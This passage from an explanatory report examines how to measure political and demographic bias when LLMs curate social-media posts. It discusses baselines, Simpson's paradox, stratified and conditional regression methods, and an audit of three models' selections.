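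The audit's main text gives some of these numbers in the wrong units. It reports the controversial result as "+0.167 pp" (percentage points), but 0.167 is a fraction, equal to 16.7 points. Taken literally, the figure would make the largest of the six gains less than a fifth of a point, so the six could not average 9.0. The text makes the same mistake for authors whom the audit labels as not belonging to a minority, giving their gap as −0.064 percentage points instead of −6.4. That gap is larger than the average loss for right-leaning authors, but the audit doesn't draw strong conclusions from it because the minority status of nearly half the authors was unknown.

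### Did the models invert the pool?

The averages do not support Pagan and colleagues' claim that the recommendations "systematically invert the platform's political composition". Adding the gaps to the pool shares gives the following results.

| | Share of pool | Share of picks | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 17.9% | 26.9% | 15.0% |
| Right-leaning | 43.4% | 39.2% | 9.0% |
| Everyone else | 38.7% | 33.9% | 8.8% |

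A left-leaning post was about 1.7 times as likely to be picked as a right-leaning one, which is a large difference. But an average top ten still held about four right-leaning posts and fewer than three left-leaning ones. Right-leaning posts outnumbered left-leaning ones by 2.4 to 1 in the pool, and the models reduced that ratio to about 1.5 to 1 in their picks.

This is the base-rate effect described at the start of the report. Because the left-leaning group has fewer posts, it would need a selection rate more than 2.4 times the right-leaning group's to have more picks in the top ten. A report of the pooled results should give both the shares of picks and the selection rates.

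The other averages rule out an inversion of the order even under the controversial wording, the obvious candidate because it raised left-leaning authors to 34.6% of the picks. The gaps for right-leaning authors average −4.2 points across the six wordings, or about −25 in total. The informative, general and engaging wordings account for −19.3, which leaves about −6 for the other three. Right-leaning authors lost ground on average under every wording except engaging, so none of those three gaps is positive, and none can be much below −6. Right-leaning authors therefore kept at least 37% of the picks under the controversial, neutral and popular wordings, more than left-leaning authors had under any of them. They had 47% under the engaging wording, which rules out an inversion there too.

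The order could still have inverted under the informative and general wordings. Right-leaning authors fell to 31.0% and 32.9% of the picks under these wordings, so left-leaning authors would have had to gain more than 13.1 and 15.0 points, respectively, to pass them. The left-leaning gains under informative, general and engaging add up to about 23 points, which is enough for an inversion under one of the two wordings, but not both unless left-leaning authors lost about five points under engaging. These bounds apply to averages over the three models. Claude alone may have inverted the order under some wordings, since it disfavoured right-leaning authors the most. But on average, at least four of the six wordings did not invert the order, which is hard to reconcile with the word "systematically".

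The audit's abstract more accurately states that the models over-represented left-leaning authors even though right-leaning authors were the largest group in the pool.

### Choosing a baseline

The choice of baseline can change which group appears to benefit. In the April audit, left-leaning authors received an average of 26.9% of the picks and right-leaning authors 39.2%. The table compares these shares with four baselines. The population figures are invented.

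| Baseline | Left: baseline share | Left: gap | Right: baseline share | Right: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate pool | 17.9% | +9.0 | 43.4% | −4.2 |
| Posts passed over | 16.9% | +10.0 | 43.9% | −4.7 |
| Population with 30% on each side | 30.0% | −3.1 | 30.0% | +9.2 |
| Equal thirds (left, right, everyone else) | 33.3% | −6.4 | 33.3% | +5.9 |

The top two rows differ only by the factor of 0.9 that separates the April and November measures. To see where it comes from, let s be a group's share of the picks, r its share of the posts passed over and p its share of the pool. When the curator picks 10 posts out of 100, one-tenth of the pool consists of picks and nine-tenths of rejected posts, so

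p = 0.1s + 0.9r

Subtracting both sides from s gives

s − p = 0.9s − 0.9r = 0.9 × (s − r)

The two gaps therefore always have the same sign, and the multiplier is the fraction of posts that the curator rejects. If the curator picked half of the posts, the gap against the pool would be half as large as the gap against the rejected posts, so comparing audits with different selection fractions needs more care.

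The population baseline is very different because it also depends on who posts. If 30% of a country's adults lean left but they write only 17.9% of the posts, a curator can favour their posts and still give them less than a 30% share. An auditor of the whole platform might want to know this, but for an auditor of the curator, it mixes the model's choices with decisions people made before the model ranked anything. The relevant population is also debatable, since it could be the adults of one country, the platform's users or only the people who post.

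The result of an equal-shares standard depends on how the auditor groups authors. With three groups, each group's fair share is a third, and left-leaning authors fall 6.4 percentage points short. If the auditor split "everyone else" into centrists and authors whose leaning is unknown, each group's fair share would be 25%, and left-leaning authors would be 1.9 points over. Equal shares make most sense when there is an independent reason to give sides equal time, as in a debate between two candidates.

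Some auditors may prefer to compare the picks with a "qualified pool", such as posts that meet a minimum standard. Jung and colleagues point out that deciding who is qualified amounts to deciding what to control for. An auditor who used only news posts as the baseline would be adjusting for topic, even if the report called the result a raw gap.

The candidate pool seems the best default for an audit of a curator. It consists of the posts the curator could have picked, and in a test like this one the auditor knows its composition exactly, apart from errors in the group labels. It also requires no outside estimate of the population.

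The auditor must still decide whether to count posts or authors. Suppose one group has ten authors who write one post each, and another has a single author who writes 90. If the curator picks one of the ten posts and nine of the 90, both groups have a selection rate of 10%. But nine of the ten authors in the first group reached nobody, while the author in the second reached readers nine times. A pooled rate per post is the right measure of how the curator treats posts. If the complaint is that members of a group can't get an audience, the auditor should also report the fraction of authors with at least one pick and how often each author posted.

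### The objection that no baseline is neutral

Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich challenge the idea of a fair comparison set in *The Myth of "The Algorithm"*, a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They discuss "algorithmic amplification", the extra reach an algorithm gives some content compared with a neutral alternative. The usual alternative is a feed of posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. But the platform has already influenced whom people follow through its search results, suggestions and earlier rankings, so a comparison with that feed leaves out any past favouritism that shaped it.

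Lum and Lazovich illustrate this with a simulation of 100 accounts whose interests all come from the same distribution. In each round, every account posts a number that represents its current interest, and the algorithm shows each user the posts closest to their own number. The algorithm also gives some arbitrarily chosen accounts a boost unrelated to relevance. Each user has a 5% chance of following each account they are shown. After 50 rounds, Lum and Lazovich use another five to compare how often the boosted accounts appear in the ranked feed with how often they would appear in the newest-first feed.

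When the boost stayed constant in the simulation, the comparison detected no amplification, however large the boost was. The favoured accounts had gained so many followers that the baseline feed was as skewed as the ranked one. If the first 50 rounds had been fair, the same test would have shown that a large boost gave those accounts about four times as many appearances. When a strong boost was later reduced to a small one, the comparison wrongly indicated that the favoured accounts were getting less exposure than they should.

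A candidate pool can have the same flaw. If an earlier ranking system discouraged one group until its members posted half as often, their share of the pool would already be smaller. A new curator that picked 10% of every group's posts would show no gap in selection rates. Pagan and colleagues caution that their pool's political mix is specific to one data set and may not match the platform's, but even a representative sample of posts would include the effects of the earlier system.

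The objection has less force against an audit of a curator than against an audit of a platform. Lum and Lazovich object that such comparisons capture only the marginal effect of the current ranking model, but the hundred-post test is meant to measure that effect. It would be a mistake to describe the result as the total disadvantage a group faces.

Lum and Lazovich's remedy is to drop the baseline and compare exposure across groups directly, while separately tracking how satisfied readers are with what they see. The satisfaction measure is meant to catch a platform that equalises exposure by showing people posts they don't want. This suits a working platform, which can run experiments on real users, but the hundred-post test has no readers to survey.

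Direct comparison also requires choosing a denominator. In the April audit, right-leaning authors had more total exposure (39.2% of the picks against 26.9%), but left-leaning authors had more exposure per post (a selection rate of 15.0% against 9.0%). Comparing totals in effect takes equal shares as the standard, while comparing rates takes each group's share of the pool.

Comparisons between curators avoid much of this difficulty. If two curators choose from the same pool, subtracting the same baseline from both leaves the difference between them unchanged. Left-leaning authors received 34.6% of the picks under the controversial wording and 17.8% under the popular one. The difference is 16.8 points whether an auditor measures each result against the pool, the population or an equal split.

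## The case for comparing like with like

Suppose R's authors switch from writing mostly about the news to writing mostly diaries, while the curator keeps picking the same fraction of each group's posts on each topic. R's pooled rate would fall from 14.6% to 4.4%, and R would go from leading L by 9.2 percentage points to trailing by 1.0. An auditor who looked only at pooled rates would conclude that the curator had become biased against R, although the only change was in what R's authors wrote.

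A pooled rate reflects both how the curator treats a group's posts and where those posts appear (on which topics, in which lists or in front of which users). Even a curator that treated the two groups identically within each topic would give R a ten-point lead. That lead is therefore no evidence either way about whether the curator treats a post by L differently from a similar post by R, a question that only a comparison within strata can answer.

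Comparing posts within topics is also more likely to give a result that holds for another pool, since it depends less on how many posts of each kind this pool contained, and it helps an operator decide what to change. A gap within topics suggests that the model responds to something about a group's writing, while a gap due to the topic mix could call for a different prompt. In either case, L's authors still end up with fewer readers.

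### Per-user and aggregate gaps

Prost, Packer and colleagues (2022) noted in *Simpson's Paradox in Recommender Fairness* that researchers had been using two measures of fairness that sound alike but can disagree. Both compare the exposure of relevant items from two groups. An item is relevant if the user would respond well to it, and its exposure depends on its position in the ranking.

The per-user gap is the average exposure of group 1's relevant items for one user, minus the average exposure of group 0's relevant items for that user. Averaging these gaps over all users gives a figure for the whole system. The aggregate gap is the same difference, calculated after pooling the relevant items of all users. A "user" in this work means a single request for a ranking, including details such as the time of day, so the closest equivalent in the hundred-post test is a list.

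Prost and colleagues use an example in which a social media site ranks orange and blue items for a frequent user and a casual one. Blue does better with each user, but orange does better when both users' results are combined, with an average position of 4.3 compared with 4.7 for blue. The positions below produce those averages.

| | Blue items | Orange items |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent user | 1 | 2, 3 |
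| Casual user | 6, 7 | 8 |
| Average position | 4.7 | 4.3 |

The system predicts the frequent user's preferences well and puts that user's relevant items at the top. It ranks the casual user's relevant items below the irrelevant ones. Most of the blue items are relevant to the casual user, which lowers blue's average.

### Splitting the aggregate gap

Prost and colleagues proved that the aggregate gap is the sum of two parts. For each user, let C₁ and C₀ be the numbers of relevant items from the two groups, and let T₁ and T₀ be the totals of those numbers over all users. Let N be the fraction of items that are not relevant to the user, and let Z = 1/T₁ + 1/T₀. Then, adding up over users,

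aggregate gap = Σ Z × C₁C₀/(C₁ + C₀) × per-user gap + Σ (C₁/T₁ − C₀/T₀) × N × performance

The first sum is the contribution of the per-user gaps. A user has the most weight when both groups have many relevant items for that user, because the groups' items then compete directly. A user with relevant items from only one group has a weight of zero.

The second sum is the contribution of performance. Performance is the average exposure of a user's relevant items minus that of the user's irrelevant items. The bracket is positive for users who account for a larger share of group 1's relevant items than of group 0's, so group 1 gains if the system performs well for those users.

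In the orange and blue example, let orange be group 1 and suppose that each ranking has eight items. Exposure is simply the position, so a positive gap means that orange is lower down. Orange's average position is 1.5 places below blue's for both users, and the first sum is

2 × (2/3 × 2/3 × 1.5) = +1.33

For the frequent user, the relevant items have an average position of 2 and the irrelevant ones 6, so performance is −4. For the casual user it is +4. The second sum is

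(1/3 × 5/8 × −4) + (−1/3 × 5/8 × 4) = −1.67

The total is −0.33, the difference between 4.33 and 4.67. Orange loses 1.33 places to blue because of how the system ranks the two groups for the same user, and gains 1.67 because more of its items are relevant to the user the system serves well.

The third factor, competition, is the number of relevant items a user has. It enters through C₁, C₀ and N rather than as a separate term. Suppose only the top place gets exposure. If a user has one relevant item, a perfect ranker gives it all of the exposure, but if the user has two, each gets half on average. A group whose items are relevant mainly to users with many interests will therefore have lower aggregate exposure, even if the system treats both groups identically for every user.

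Performance and competition are not fully separate. In that example, the perfect ranker has a performance of 1 for the first user and 0.5 for the second, although it ranked both users' items as well as possible. Some researchers divide a user's exposure figures by the best result possible for that user. Prost and colleagues note that this removes the effect of competition but leaves the effect of performance.

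The proof also assumes that every user has the same total exposure to give out. In a feed where some people read far more than others, a group could gain simply by being relevant to the heavy readers, so the formula would need another term.

The theorem is closely related to Kitagawa's formula but uses different weights. With topics as the strata, applying Prost and colleagues' weights to R and L would split R's 9.2-point lead into −0.9 points within topics and +10.1 points from the mix of topics, instead of −1.4 and +10.6.

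It also fits the earlier result that, with two groups, pooling lists of a fixed length can't cause a reversal. If an auditor of the hundred-post test counts all 100 posts as relevant, N is zero and so is the second sum. But pooling can cause a reversal if the auditor counts only some posts as relevant, such as those with many likes.

### Simulations and a working recommender

An operator can rarely calculate the per-user gap directly, because it usually observes each user's response to one item at most. Prost and colleagues estimate the gap by reweighting the data so that both groups have the same mix of user types. If 80% of group 1's relevant items are for frequent users and the target is 50%, each of those items gets a weight of 0.625, and each of the group's relevant items for casual users gets a weight of 2.5. This is direct standardisation with user types as the strata, each weighted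 equally.

To test the method, Prost and colleagues built a simulated recommender in which about 20% of the items were relevant to a typical user. The system ranked items by their true relevance plus random noise, and added a fixed bonus for items in group 1. They could keep this bonus the same while changing performance and competition by varying the noise and the similarity of group 1's items to one another.

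Across 160 simulations, the aggregate gap differed from the true per-user gap by 4.0 percentage points on average, while the reweighted estimate differed by 0.9 points. The conditions were favourable because the reweighting model received the full user descriptions that the simulation had used to calculate relevance. Operators of real systems know only some of the user characteristics that affect relevance.

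Prost and colleagues then applied the method to a live recommender. For some requests, the system had picked an item at random and moved it near the top. They kept the cases where the user clicked on the item and was satisfied with it, and estimated its normal exposure from its position before the move. Relevant items from group 1 had less exposure than those from group 0, but had more after reweighting for several user characteristics.

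Outsiders can't check this result. Prost and colleagues withheld the absolute exposure figures because of their sensitivity, so their charts show only the direction and relative size of the gaps. The paper doesn't name the recommender or the groups, and it describes the user characteristics only by example, as features of a user's past behaviour or query.

The paper presents the result as a real case of Simpson's paradox, but that depends on whether the definition requires the gap to reverse for every type of user. Reweighting changed the direction of the average gap, but the paper doesn't report separate gaps for each type. Group 1 may have led for most types and trailed for others, as women did in admissions to Berkeley's six largest departments.

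### Work since 2022

In *Matched Pair Calibration for Ranking Fairness*, Korevaar, McConnell and colleagues (2023) of Meta simulated a setting like the one Prost and colleagues describe. They found that a standard comparison across all users failed to detect a fairness problem in the model. The simulation result supports the mechanism, but it doesn't test the result from the working recommender.

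Korevaar and colleagues' method compares pairs of items from different groups that a system scored almost equally for the same request. Because the scores are so close, users should like the two items about equally on average. If the slightly lower-scored items from one group are more popular than their partners, the system has been undervaluing that group. Korevaar and colleagues demonstrated the method on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings.

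An auditor of an LLM curator usually has no scores to match on. *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu, 2021) introduces a test that uses only the order of the items and compares neighbours in the ranking. It can miss a small bias, because the item in third place may be better than the one in fourth. Both methods also require data on how readers responded, and the hundred-post test has no readers.

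Comparing within categories does not always remove the effect of the mix. *Hidden Disparities in Ranking* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) proposes a measure of how well a system serves two groups of users within each category, such as managerial jobs. But the measure is an average over all users in a group, including those with no interest in the category, so a gap can partly reflect how often each group wants managerial jobs. The paper suggests a variant that counts only interested users. A ranking audit has the same problem if it compares how many news posts the curator picked from each group instead of what fraction of each group's news posts it picked.

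Pooling can also hide which kinds of searches the attention came from. In *What's in a Query*, Balagopalan, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider two equally relevant people who receive the same total attention, one mostly from favourable searches and the other mostly from unfavourable ones. Adding up the attention makes the ranking look fairer than it is. In the audits by Pagan and colleagues, a top-ten place counts as a selection under either the informative or the controversial wording, though an author might much prefer to be selected under the informative one.

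On the other hand, Balagopalan and colleagues explain why many researchers combine results across searches. Someone has to come first in a list, and attention falls quickly further down, so a single ranking can't give equal attention to equally relevant people. Supporters of per-list comparisons can accept this, because they can compare the groups within each list and then average the results over many lists.

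### Conditional demographic disparity

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, recommend comparisons within strata as baseline evidence in European discrimination cases. Their measure, conditional demographic disparity, builds on demographic disparity, which is a group's share of the rejected cases minus its share of the selected ones. A positive value means the group is disfavoured. Demographic disparity is the November audit's representation gap with the sign reversed.

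In the R and L example, L wrote 4,730 of the 9,000 rejected posts and 270 of the 1,000 selected ones. L's pooled disparity is therefore 0.526 − 0.270 = +0.26. To get the conditional version, an auditor calculates the disparity within each topic and takes an average weighted by the number of posts. AWS's *Conditional Demographic Disparity (CDD)*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud-computing business, gives the formula as

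CDD = (1/n) × Σ nᵢ × DDᵢ

where DDᵢ is the disparity in stratum i, nᵢ is the number of observations there and n is the total.

| | L's share of rejected posts | L's share of selected posts | L's disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 19.6% | 21.7% | −0.02 |
| Diaries | 79.9% | 87.5% | −0.08 |
| Weighted average | | | −0.05 |
| Pooled | 52.6% | 27.0% | +0.26 |

Each topic has half the posts, so L's conditional disparity is −0.05, slightly in L's favour. Wachter and colleagues find a similar change for the six Berkeley departments. Women were 46% of the rejected applicants and 32% of the admitted ones, a disparity of +0.14. Conditioning on department changes these figures to 40% and 42%, a disparity of −0.02.

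The measure is easy to calculate and explain, but it can depend heavily on a few picks. The diary stratum gets half the weight despite having only 80 picks. If the curator had given six of L's diary places to R, L's disparity in diaries would be zero, and the conditional disparity would shrink from −0.05 to −0.01. The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio has the opposite weakness, since it gives diaries only 6% of the weight.

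Disparities in opposite directions can also cancel when averaged across strata. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024) describes a penalty that uses the size of the disparity in each stratum and ignores its sign. This avoids cancellation, but the penalty no longer shows which group is ahead.

Wachter and colleagues use the measure only to report the size of a disparity, and they leave judges to decide which factors to condition on and how much disparity is too much. They prefer reporting the size to relying on a significance test, because a system that handles millions of people will produce statistically significant differences too small to matter.

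### Comparing posts within one list

An LLM curator picks ten posts from a list of 100, so a post's chances depend on the other 99. Ordinary logistic regression, the usual method for yes-or-no outcomes, estimates each post's chance of selection from that post's features alone, as if the curator judged posts one at a time and could pick any number of them.

An invented example shows the error. A curator picks one post from each list of ten, and any post by A is twice as likely to be picked as any post by B in the same list. Half of the lists have one post by A and nine by B, and the other half have nine by A and one by B.

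| | Chance for each A post | Chance for each B post |
|---|---|---|
| One A, nine B | 18.2% | 9.1% |
| Nine A, one B | 10.5% | 5.3% |
| All lists | 11.3% | 8.7% |

The curator favours A by two to one in every list, but the pooled rates differ by a factor of only 1.3. Most of A's posts are in lists full of other posts by A, where the competition is stronger. An ordinary regression on the pooled posts would underestimate the curator's preference because it doesn't account for this competition.

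In their November audit, Pagan and colleagues instead used conditional logistic regression, which compares posts only with others in the same list. Each post gets a weight of exp(x·β), where x is the post's features, such as its author's group, and β is the estimated coefficients. If the curator picks one post, each post's probability of being picked is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights in the list. In the example above, A's posts have a weight of 2 and B's a weight of 1, so the only A post in the first kind of list is picked with probability 2/11, or 18.2%.

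With ten picks, the regression considers whole sets of posts. The likelihood of the curator's actual choice K from a list is

L(β) = exp(Σ x·β over the ten posts in K) ÷ Σ exp(Σ x·β over the ten posts in S)

where the outer sum in the denominator runs over every possible set S of ten posts. There are about 17 trillion such sets in a list of 100, so the software uses a recursive shortcut. The regression then finds the β that makes the choices in all lists together most likely. Pagan and colleagues had 9,000 such choices to work with across all their combinations of settings.

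Anything that is the same for every post in a list, such as the model, the wording or an unusually newsy week, multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction equally and cancels out, so the auditor doesn't need to adjust for it. An ordinary regression can attribute differences between lists to the authors' groups, which is the reason Pagan and colleagues give for avoiding it.

Comparing posts within a list does not hold their topic fixed, so an auditor who wants to do that must add topic to the features. When Pagan and colleagues added topic and other content features, the median coefficient among the significant group associations shrank by about a third.

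The method also assumes that two posts' relative chances of being picked stay the same whatever else is in the list. A curator that avoided picking two posts about the same event would break this assumption. Once it had picked one report of an election result, a second report would be less likely to be picked relative to a diary post.

### A party and its politicians

The problem of whether to compare groups or their members had already come up in the best-known audit of Twitter, *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021). The study used an experiment that Twitter started in 2016, when the company introduced a personalised feed but kept a random 1% of its users on the old one, which showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. In the study, the personalised feed ranked posts with the machine-learning models of 2020, so the results are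 not evidence about today's X or about LLM curators.

The researchers measured the share of users in each feed who saw politicians' posts. An amplification of 0% means that this share was the same in the personalised feed as in the old one, and 100% means that it was twice as large. The data covered 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries, from April to August 2020.

When Huszár and colleagues treated each party's posts as one set, the main right-wing party had significantly higher amplification than the main left-wing party in every country except Germany. In Canada, amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals, and in the United Kingdom it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. But when they measured each politician separately in Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, they found no significant association between party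 and amplification. Some politicians' reach grew by as much as 400%, while others reached fewer people than in the old feed.

Huszár and colleagues explain that both results can be true because politicians' audiences overlap. A party's reach counts each person once, however many of its politicians that person sees. Suppose two politicians in one party each reach 100 people in the old feed and 200 in the new one, so each has an amplification of 100%. If they reach the same 100 people in the old feed and two separate groups of 200 in the new one, the party's reach goes from 100 to 400, an amplification of 300%. If their audiences are separate in the old feed and identical in the new one, the party's reach stays at 200, an amplification of 0%.

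This differs from Simpson's paradox because the party's figure is not a weighted average of its members' figures, so no reweighting of the politicians would reconcile the two results. The lack of a significant association is also weak evidence that the parties' members fared equally, since politicians in the same party varied so much that a moderate difference between parties could have gone undetected.

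The party figure shows how many people hear from a party at all, while the individual figures better show whether a typical member gains or loses. *Stairway to Fairness* (2025), a study of recommender systems, similarly found that measures of fairness between groups of users often hide unfairness between individuals. The hundred-post test avoids overlap because it counts posts, so the auditor can add up selections without counting anyone twice.

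Amplification also depended on the reader. In *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (2023), far-left participants saw about 22% more of the posts by far-left accounts they followed than they would have without the algorithm's ranking. The estimate for right-leaning accounts was −11%, but it was too uncertain to rule out zero effect. An average over all readers would therefore depend partly on who took part, the effect Prost and colleagues describe.

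### Can strata explain any gap away?

Critics of adjustment object that an auditor can make any gap disappear by choosing suitable strata. In the extreme case, an auditor could divide the posts into those the curator picked and those it passed over. Both groups would then have a selection rate of 100% in the first stratum and 0% in the second, leaving no gap in either. No auditor would do this openly, but stratifying by a long list of content features, or by a score from a model trained to predict the curator's choices, can have nearly the same effect.

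The way conditions are commonly chosen makes this worry more serious. In *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023) tried conditional demographic disparity on three data sets, using prior convictions, education and grade averages as the conditions. They say that legal or subject experts should choose the conditions and admit that their own choice was arbitrary. But they also followed earlier advice to consider how strongly a factor is related to both the group and the outcome. The factors most strongly related to both can change the gap the most, whether or not they are good reasons for a decision.

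Searching through many possible strata can also mislead. Wachter and colleagues warn that an unbiased system will appear biased in some subgroups by chance, and recommend using combined results when there is no prior reason to single out a subgroup. The results can also seem to confirm one another when they don't. Yang and colleagues point out that many detected cases of Simpson's paradox are redundant because different variables divide the data into the same subsets.

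Defenders of adjustment reply that these objections are reasons to choose strata carefully and in public. An auditor can name the strata and explain the choice before seeing any results, then publish the pooled gap beside the adjusted one. Readers who reject the explanation can use the pooled gap instead.

An auditor can also include a doubtful variable but cap its effect at a justifiable level, as Ian Ayres suggested. Jung and colleagues consider such caps hard to set and defend. They make a narrower adjustment, then test how much the result could change if the analysis had missed a factor related to both group and decision. The racial disparities in police searches appeared robust to this test.

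The objection also applies more to some strata than to others. In the hundred-post test, the lists exist before the model chooses, so an auditor who compares posts within lists has not picked the strata to suit the result. The user characteristics in the working recommender are more open to suspicion, since Prost and colleagues selected them from experience with the product and did not publish the full list. Topics fall somewhere in between, because an auditor can prevent a search for a convenient result by fixing the topic classes in advance, but people can still disagree about whether topic is a fair reason to pick one post over another.

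## Whether topic is a fair reason for selection or a route for bias

An auditor can't tell from counts of shown and picked posts alone whether to compare groups overall or within topics. Lindley and Novick (1979), in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, showed why with two examples that use the same numbers. In one, doctors treat 40 of 80 patients, and some of the 80 recover. In the other, a farmer grows 40 plants of a white variety and 40 of a black one, and some give a high yield.

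| | Treated patients, or white plants | Untreated patients, or black plants |
|---|---|---|
| Men, or tall plants | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Women, or short plants | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| All | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

In Lindley and Novick's medical example, treated patients recover more often than untreated patients overall, but less often among both men and women. Lindley and Novick would use the separate rates for men and women and advise against the treatment, even for a patient whose sex is unknown. In their farming example, however, they would plant the white variety, which does better overall, although it does worse among both tall and short plants.

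*Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) explains the difference by asking what causes what. A treatment can't change a patient's sex, but sex affects both who gets the treatment and who recovers, so it is a common cause. Doctors gave the treatment mostly to men, who recover more often anyway, and this raised its overall recovery rate. Plant height does depend on the variety. White seed tends to grow into tall plants, and tall plants yield well, so holding height fixed would ignore one of the white variety's advantages. Height is a mediator, a variable through which one thing affects another.

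The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a real example in which the pooled figures are the right ones. Between 1992 and 2002, average verbal scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, fell among students at every grade level, from 619 to 607 for those with an A+ average and from 434 to 424 for those with a C. But the average for all students rose from 501 to 516. Schools had become more generous with grades, so the best B students moved into the A range, where they were among the weakest. This lowered the average in both groups, although students overall had not got worse.

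Simpson's 1951 paper also described a third case, a pack of cards in which two features of the card faces were unrelated but became related once he separated the cards with paint on them from the rest. Hernán, Clayton and Keiding pointed out in 2011 that both features influenced which cards had paint, making the paint a common effect. Simpson thought the combined table gave the sensible answer here, and Pearl's analysis leads to the same conclusion.

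Pearl gives a rule that covers all three cases. An analyst draws an arrow from each cause to its effect and traces every path between the two variables of interest. The analyst should leave open any path that follows the arrows from the first variable to the second, because it carries the first variable's effect, and must block any path that begins with an arrow pointing into the first variable, because it carries a misleading association. Holding a common cause fixed blocks a path, but holding a common effect fixed can open one. Arah (2008), in *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox*, treats the paradox as a problem of choosing which variables to adjust for and warns against basing that choice on statistical criteria alone.

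### From author group to topic to selection

In a ranking audit, topic is a mediator, like the height of the plants, if an author's group influences which topics the author writes about and topic influences whether the curator picks the post. The pooled gap is then the whole association between group and selection, and the gap within topics is the part that does not go through topic. In the news-and-diaries example, R's 9.2-point pooled lead was the whole association, and the 1.4-point deficit was the part left after Kitagawa's formula removed the effect of the topic mix.

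Pearl proves that an action that raises the chance of an outcome in every subgroup must also raise it overall, provided the action doesn't change the relative sizes of the subgroups. Giving people a drug, for example, doesn't change how many of them are men. But replacing R's authors with L's would change the share of posts about news, so the theorem doesn't rule out a reversal in that case.

Both the total effect and its separate routes can be worth knowing. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an example by Hesslow in which birth control pills promote blood clots through a chemical in the blood, but also prevent pregnancy, which causes clots too. A woman deciding whether to take the pill needs to know the net effect, while a company trying to make a safer pill needs to know about the chemical. Similarly, an author wants to know the total effect on visibility, and an engineer trying to reduce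 a gap wants to know which route produces it.

To call either gap causal, an auditor must make assumptions that the counts can't test. One is how group and topic are causally related. Writing about the news can't change someone's age, so age clearly comes first. The order is less clear for political leaning, because following the news may move someone to the left or right and also lead them to post about it. Interest in news would then be a common cause, and an auditor could argue for holding topic fixed as a stand-in for it. The same counts could arise whether political leaning affects topic or interest in news affects both.

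Interpreting the pooled gap as causal also requires that nothing else influences both group membership and selection. Older authors in the November audit, for instance, were more likely to be married and religious. If a curator favours what older people write, part of the pooled gap between religious and non-religious authors will be due to age.

Interpreting the gap within topics also requires assuming that nothing unmeasured affects both topic and selection. Suppose education makes people more likely to write about news and also to write the longer posts that a curator prefers. If young people seldom write about news, those who do may be unusually well educated. They could be selected more often than older authors who write about news because of their education, even if youth itself gave them no advantage.

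Some philosophers doubt that the paradox is always about causes. Dong, Cai and Zhao, in *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding*, argue that misleading common causes cannot explain every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites an example by Bandyopadhyay and colleagues in which big marbles are more often red than small ones in each of two bags, but less often red when the bags are combined. People find this surprising even though the example involves no causes. Likewise, an auditor can report that the curator picked 730 posts by R and 270 by L without making causal assumptions, but needs them to claim that the curator penalises L for its politics.

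### Likes and followers

Adjusting for likes or follower counts to compare posts of similar quality can create a gap between groups where none exists. Suppose groups A and B each wrote 500 good posts and 500 dull ones, and the curator picks 18% of the good posts and 2% of the dull ones from each group. Readers like A's posts more readily, so 80% of A's good posts and 40% of its dull ones get many likes, compared with 40% and 10% for B.

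| | A: shown | A: picked | B: shown | B: picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many likes | 600 | 76 (12.7%) | 250 | 37 (14.8%) |
| Few likes | 400 | 24 (6.0%) | 750 | 63 (8.4%) |
| All posts | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 1,000 | 100 (10%) |

An auditor who held likes fixed would conclude that the curator favours B, even though the curator treats both groups identically. B's posts have to be better than A's to earn the same number of likes, so among posts with similar likes, B's are better on average.

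Epidemiologists call a variable like this a collider. *Reevaluating the protective effect of smoking on preeclampsia risk*, a medical paper on the same kind of error, defines it as a variable influenced by both the exposure and the outcome, or by a cause of each. Here the author's group and the quality of the post both affect likes, and quality also affects selection. The likes came before the curator's choice, but Pearl shows that adjusting for a variable can create bias even when it precedes the treatment.

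If the curator can see the likes, they are also a mediator. Having fewer likes would then lower B's chances of selection, and adjusting for likes would both hide that disadvantage and create a false advantage.

Automatic searches for the right subgroups do not solve this problem. *De-paradox Tree* (Teng and Lin, 2026) presents an algorithm that splits data into subgroups to explain paradoxical results, but the algorithm assumes that users have already excluded any colliders.

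### The November 2026 audit

The November audit by Pagan and colleagues gives the most direct evidence on how much of a group's gap is due to content. It takes authors' characteristics from survey answers, which avoids the circularity of inferring them from what authors write. The words that lead a classifier to label someone conservative may also lead the curator to pick or reject the post.

The models were GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the five levels of context were:

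- the text of the posts alone;
- the text and figures about the author's account, such as followers;
- the text and figures about the post, such as likes and retweets;
- the text and both sets of figures;
- all of these, plus the author's nine survey answers.

The panel was 54.1% female and 78.7% white, and 44% of its members were 55 or older. Democrats made up 43.8% of the panel and Republicans 22.4%. Pagan and colleagues note that the panel was older and more centrist than Twitter's users as a whole, so the results are not estimates for the platform.

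When given only the text of the posts, the models strongly favoured news. With the prompt "Rank these posts", news made up a share of the selected posts that was 27.6 percentage points higher than its share of the posts not selected. The models also tended to pick longer, more negative and more opinionated posts, and to avoid posts that mentioned other users. Topic had the strongest association with selection of all the features measured, accounting for 4.4% of the variation. Ideology, the strongest demographic attribute, accounted for 0.4%.

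News made up 15.3% of the posts by authors aged 18–24 and 48.7% of those by authors aged 65 and over. In the published figures, news was 34.7% of the pool and its share of the picks was 27.6 points higher, at about 60%. This implies that the models picked about 17% of news posts and 6% of other posts. If selection depended only on whether a post was news, the selection rate would be roughly 7.9% for the youngest authors and 11.5% for the oldest.

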